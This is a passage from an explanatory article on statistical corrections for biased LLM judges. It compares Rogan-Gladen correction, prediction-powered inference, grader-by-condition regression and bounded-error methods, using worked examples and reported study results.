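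Fiedler tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the answer they had chosen. The answer key supplied the reference labels. The differences in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points) were:

| | Mathematics | Biology | Law |
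|---|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma and Qwen | 0.40 and 0.52 | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.14 and 0.18 |
| **True difference** | **+0.3** | **+4.8** | **+2.6** |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 | +2.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 | +12.6 |
| Corrected with each model's own | −3.7 | −0.2 | −13.0 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a moderate error into a huge one, and its 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, excluded the true difference. Using each model's own error rates removed this false precision, but the interval widened to between −63.5 and +52.8.

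The uncorrected difference in law was almost exactly right, but only because the judge happened to overrate both models by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled. The shared correction then divided this good estimate by a very small J.

An inconclusive test of whether J differs between the two models is weak evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for both, so it does not establish that sharing is safe. Fiedler recommends estimating the difference in J, and in mathematics the interval for that difference included zero, which a researcher might have taken as permission to share. But with sharing, the corrected difference in accuracy was −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the models were almost equally accurate.

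#### Borrowing labels from the previous version

Developers often have labels for the previous version of a model and would like to reuse them. Li tested this on the 20 pairs of coding agents described earlier, correcting each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one. The correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

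The judges were weak, with a median J between 0.19 and 0.38. The correction divides by J, and dividing by such a small number also enlarges random error, so it would have done some harm even if the judges had treated both versions alike. In simulations where they did, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7. With the actual judges, the error grew more than fivefold, so differences in how they treated the two versions must explain much of the increase.

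In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%. This happens when, for example, the measured rate is lower than the false-positive rate the researcher assumed. An impossible rate is a good reason to reject a correction, but checking for one isn't enough, because the increase in error was nearly as large in the comparisons where the corrected rate was possible.

The correction did less harm with stronger judges, but it still made the comparisons worse on average. Claude Opus 5.5 graded only part of the coding data because of an outage, and on that part the correction raised its average error from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The harm was also smaller in the web-agent data, where Li borrowed error rates from a different agent instead of an earlier version and the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

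### Separate corrections from small samples

Crayton corrected each prompt's results with that prompt's own error rates. This reduced the pipeline's estimate of the difference between the confidence and neutral prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, compared with 7.0 by the main rater's labels. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so even the direction of the difference was uncertain.

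The calibration set was the representative sample, which had only 48 responses for each prompt. The corrected difference depends too much on single labels to support a conclusion. If the pipeline had wrongly flagged four of the responses to the confidence prompt instead of five, the corrected difference would have been 5.6 points instead of 3.2.

More labels would narrow the interval, but the correction also assumed that the pipeline's error rates were the same in the calibration responses as in the 300 pairs being compared, even though the two came from different samples. Crayton already had labels for all 300 pairs and sensibly relied on those.

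### Correcting the difference directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the judge's error rates. It starts with the judged difference and adds the average correction that people make on a labelled sample:

estimated difference = judged difference on all items + average of (human difference − judged difference) on labelled pairs

Suppose the 200 labelled answers in each language respond to the same 200 requests. People find 20 unsafe answers in English and 28 in Swahili, a difference of +4.0 points. Among the same 400 answers, the judge flags 27 in English and 25 in Swahili, a difference of −1.0. The correction is the first difference minus the second, or +5.0 points. Adding it to the judged difference of −0.8 on the other 1,000 requests gives an estimate of +4.2.

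This estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is in either language, as long as the labelled requests are a random sample of those in the study. If they contain a larger share of unsafe answers than the study does, the average correction will generally be wrong. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the share of positives differed between the labelled set and the study. Prediction-powered inference was biased, but the Rogan-Gladen correction was not.

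A noisy judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimated difference = human difference on labelled pairs + λ × (judged difference on all items − judged difference on labelled pairs)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Fiedler points out that the Rogan-Gladen correction for a single rate has the same form, with λ fixed at 1/J, so it relies more on a judge the worse the judge is. This explains why it is so imprecise with a weak judge. In the Swahili example, 1/J is 1.8, but the most precise estimate would use a weight of about 0.5.

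The uncertainty in the difference would be as follows, with 200 labels in each language and ignoring any benefit from pairing:

| Method | Uncertainty in the difference |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, separate error rates | ±9.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weights | ±5.1 points |

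In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction but divided them between the two models. It estimated a difference of −0.9 points in mathematics and +1.1 in law, and both intervals contained the true difference. In biology it got the direction right but estimated +14.9 points, with an interval from +5.9 to +23.7, when the true difference was +4.8. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers when the judge is this weak, so a labelled sample that happened to favour Gemma could explain the overestimate.

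### How many labels does a judge save?

With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged outputs, prediction-powered inference multiplies the value of each human label by:

efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 gives 100 human labels the precision of 133, and a correlation of 0.9 gives them the precision of 526. In the example, the factor is about 2.3 in English and 1.5 in Swahili. A researcher who wants equally precise rates in the two languages therefore needs more human labels in Swahili, where they are probably harder to get.

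Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The saving can be much smaller. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly labels 80% of both its right and its wrong answers, the efficiency factor is only 1.36. The savings in their experiments were also smaller than the theoretical limit.

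The limit matters most for evaluations of the newest models, because a judge more accurate than the model may not exist. It doesn't apply if a reference answer or some other advantage makes the judge more accurate.

#### Why a comparison saves fewer labels

Using a judge usually saves fewer labels when estimating the difference between two versions of an agent than when estimating one version's success rate. The two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and those tasks contribute nothing to the difference. The judge still makes mistakes on them, so the comparison has less real variation to detect but much of the same noise from the judge's errors.

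Li's third proposition gives the size of this effect for a judge with the same error rates on both versions:

gain for the difference = gain for one rate × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

The gain is the efficiency factor minus one, r is the correlation between the two versions' true results on the same task, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula also assumes that the results and the errors vary equally for both versions. If r is 0.6 and r_e is 0.2, a judge that makes 100 labels worth 130 for estimating one version's success rate makes 100 labelled pairs worth only 115 for estimating the difference. Pairing the tasks is still worthwhile because it makes the human comparison itself more precise.

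PPI++ narrowed the intervals only slightly in Li's data. In simulated audits of the coding agents, Li used the test results for 80 tasks as the labels for both versions. The 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 points wide with PPI++. Giving the judge full weight widened it to 19.8 points. The gain was larger for the web agents, where PPI++ reduced the width from 15.8 to 13.8 points.

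Choosing which tasks to label didn't help much. For the coding agents, Li tried labelling more of the tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed, but the interval was 15.0 points wide, about the same as with a random sample and no judge. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised the efficiency factor for the difference from 1.08 to 1.15, at three times the grading cost.

Li also calculated how many labels a typical decision needs. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a 300-task benchmark, a developer needs to label about 217 pairs without a judge, or 202 with a judge whose ρ for the difference is 0.46. To show that the difference would also hold on future tasks of the same kind, the developer needs about 778 pairs without the judge or 613 with it, both more than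 the benchmark contains.

With 20 labelled tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, mainly because so few labels were available to set the method's weight. Li suggests a minimum of roughly 40 tasks. By comparison, intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true difference in 80% of the coding comparisons.

### Regression with a grader-by-condition term

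The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has proposed estimating the model's behaviour and the judge's bias together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each grade as the result of an underlying score, with cutoffs that turn it into a grade from 1 to 10. With language as the condition, their model is:

underlying score = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(language) + β₃(grader, language)

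β₀ is the average, β₁ is how generous each grader is overall, and β₂ is the difference between the languages that all the graders see. The last term, β₃, is how much a particular grader departs from this pattern in a particular language. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a range of plausible values for each term.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the grader-by-condition term with simulated scores from a human and two judges. All three grade answers from two models, LLM A and LLM B, and each judge comes from the same family as one of the models. In the analysis, LLM A gives better answers and both judges are stricter than the human. The judges also appear to favour their own families, although the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

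A judge that scores LLM A higher than LLM B isn't necessarily biased, because LLM A may be better. The evidence of bias is a larger gap in the judge's scores than in the human's. The simulation illustrates how the method works, so it isn't evidence of how biased real judges are.

The same model can include the length of each answer, the difficulty of each question and differences between human graders. A researcher could then test whether a judge's apparent bias in Swahili disappears after accounting for length. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the paper, describes using the fitted model to simulate how well graders would agree without their systematic biases.

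The grader-by-condition term doesn't directly show whether a judge's error rates differ between conditions. It would be nonzero even for the earlier judge, which had the same error rates in both conditions. That judge turned true rates of 10% and 20% into 13.5% and 22.0%, which shrinks the difference in log-odds (the scale this kind of regression uses for yes-or-no labels) from 0.81 to 0.59. The term still measures the gap between the judged comparison and the human one, which is what the researcher needs to correct.

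#### What happens without human scores?

Without human scores, the grader-by-condition term, like the Rasch model's estimate of severity, can't separate a change in the judge's bias from a change in the quality of the answers. If a judge's underlying scores are 1.0 lower in Swahili than in English, the answers could be 1.0 worse with no change in the judge's bias, or equally good with a bias of −1.0. If the researcher also knows that human scores are 0.2 lower in Swahili, the answers account for 0.2 of the drop and the judge's bias for the other 0.8.

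Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for judges that choose the better of two answers. They model each choice as depending on the answers' quality and the judge's preference for a feature such as elaborate wording. If we add a fixed amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from the judge's preference for elaboration, every predicted choice stays the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the preference fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

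A Bayesian analysis will still produce an estimate, because the prior determines the choice among explanations that fit the data equally well. In the model Xu and colleagues studied, the prior treats elaboration as unrelated to quality. They built a test in which this was true, and the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. But the same correction made results worse on two public datasets, SummEval and Nectar. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a link between quality and the feature being corrected.

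For English and Swahili, the corresponding assumption would be that the answers are equally good in both languages, which is what the study is meant to test. Xu and colleagues recommend using trusted labels to test whether a correction helps, or showing the judge the same content in two forms. Translated answers can provide those two forms, within the limits described earlier.

### What each method needs

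| Method | Human labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | One condition | The judge has the same error rates in every condition |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | Every condition, with enough positives and negatives in each | The judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled outputs |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample from every condition, paired if possible | The labelled outputs represent the rest |
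| Regression with a grader-by-condition term | Human scores in every condition | The scored outputs represent the rest, and the equation fits the data |

For most comparisons, PPI++ on a random sample of pairs is the best choice. It can handle judge error rates that differ between conditions, and it relies on the human labels when the judge is poor. Regression is more useful for scores with several levels, or when the researcher also wants to know why the judge and the humans disagree. Applying a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each condition makes sense mainly when the share of positives differs between the labelled set and the study, and the judge is accurate in both conditions.

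A researcher with too few labels for any of these methods can still use limits on the judge's error rates to calculate which true rates are possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a related approach that builds such limits into the estimate and can allow for different accuracy in different groups of items. Suppose the researcher is confident that the judge's false-positive rate is between 3% and 7% in both languages, and that its sensitivity is between 85% and 95% in English and between 50% and 70% in Swahili. The measured rates of 13.5% and 12.7% then imply true rates of about 7% to 13% in English and 9% to 21% in Swahili. These ranges overlap, so the researcher couldn't say which language was less safe, and the judge's 0.8-point difference doesn't show that Swahili was safer.
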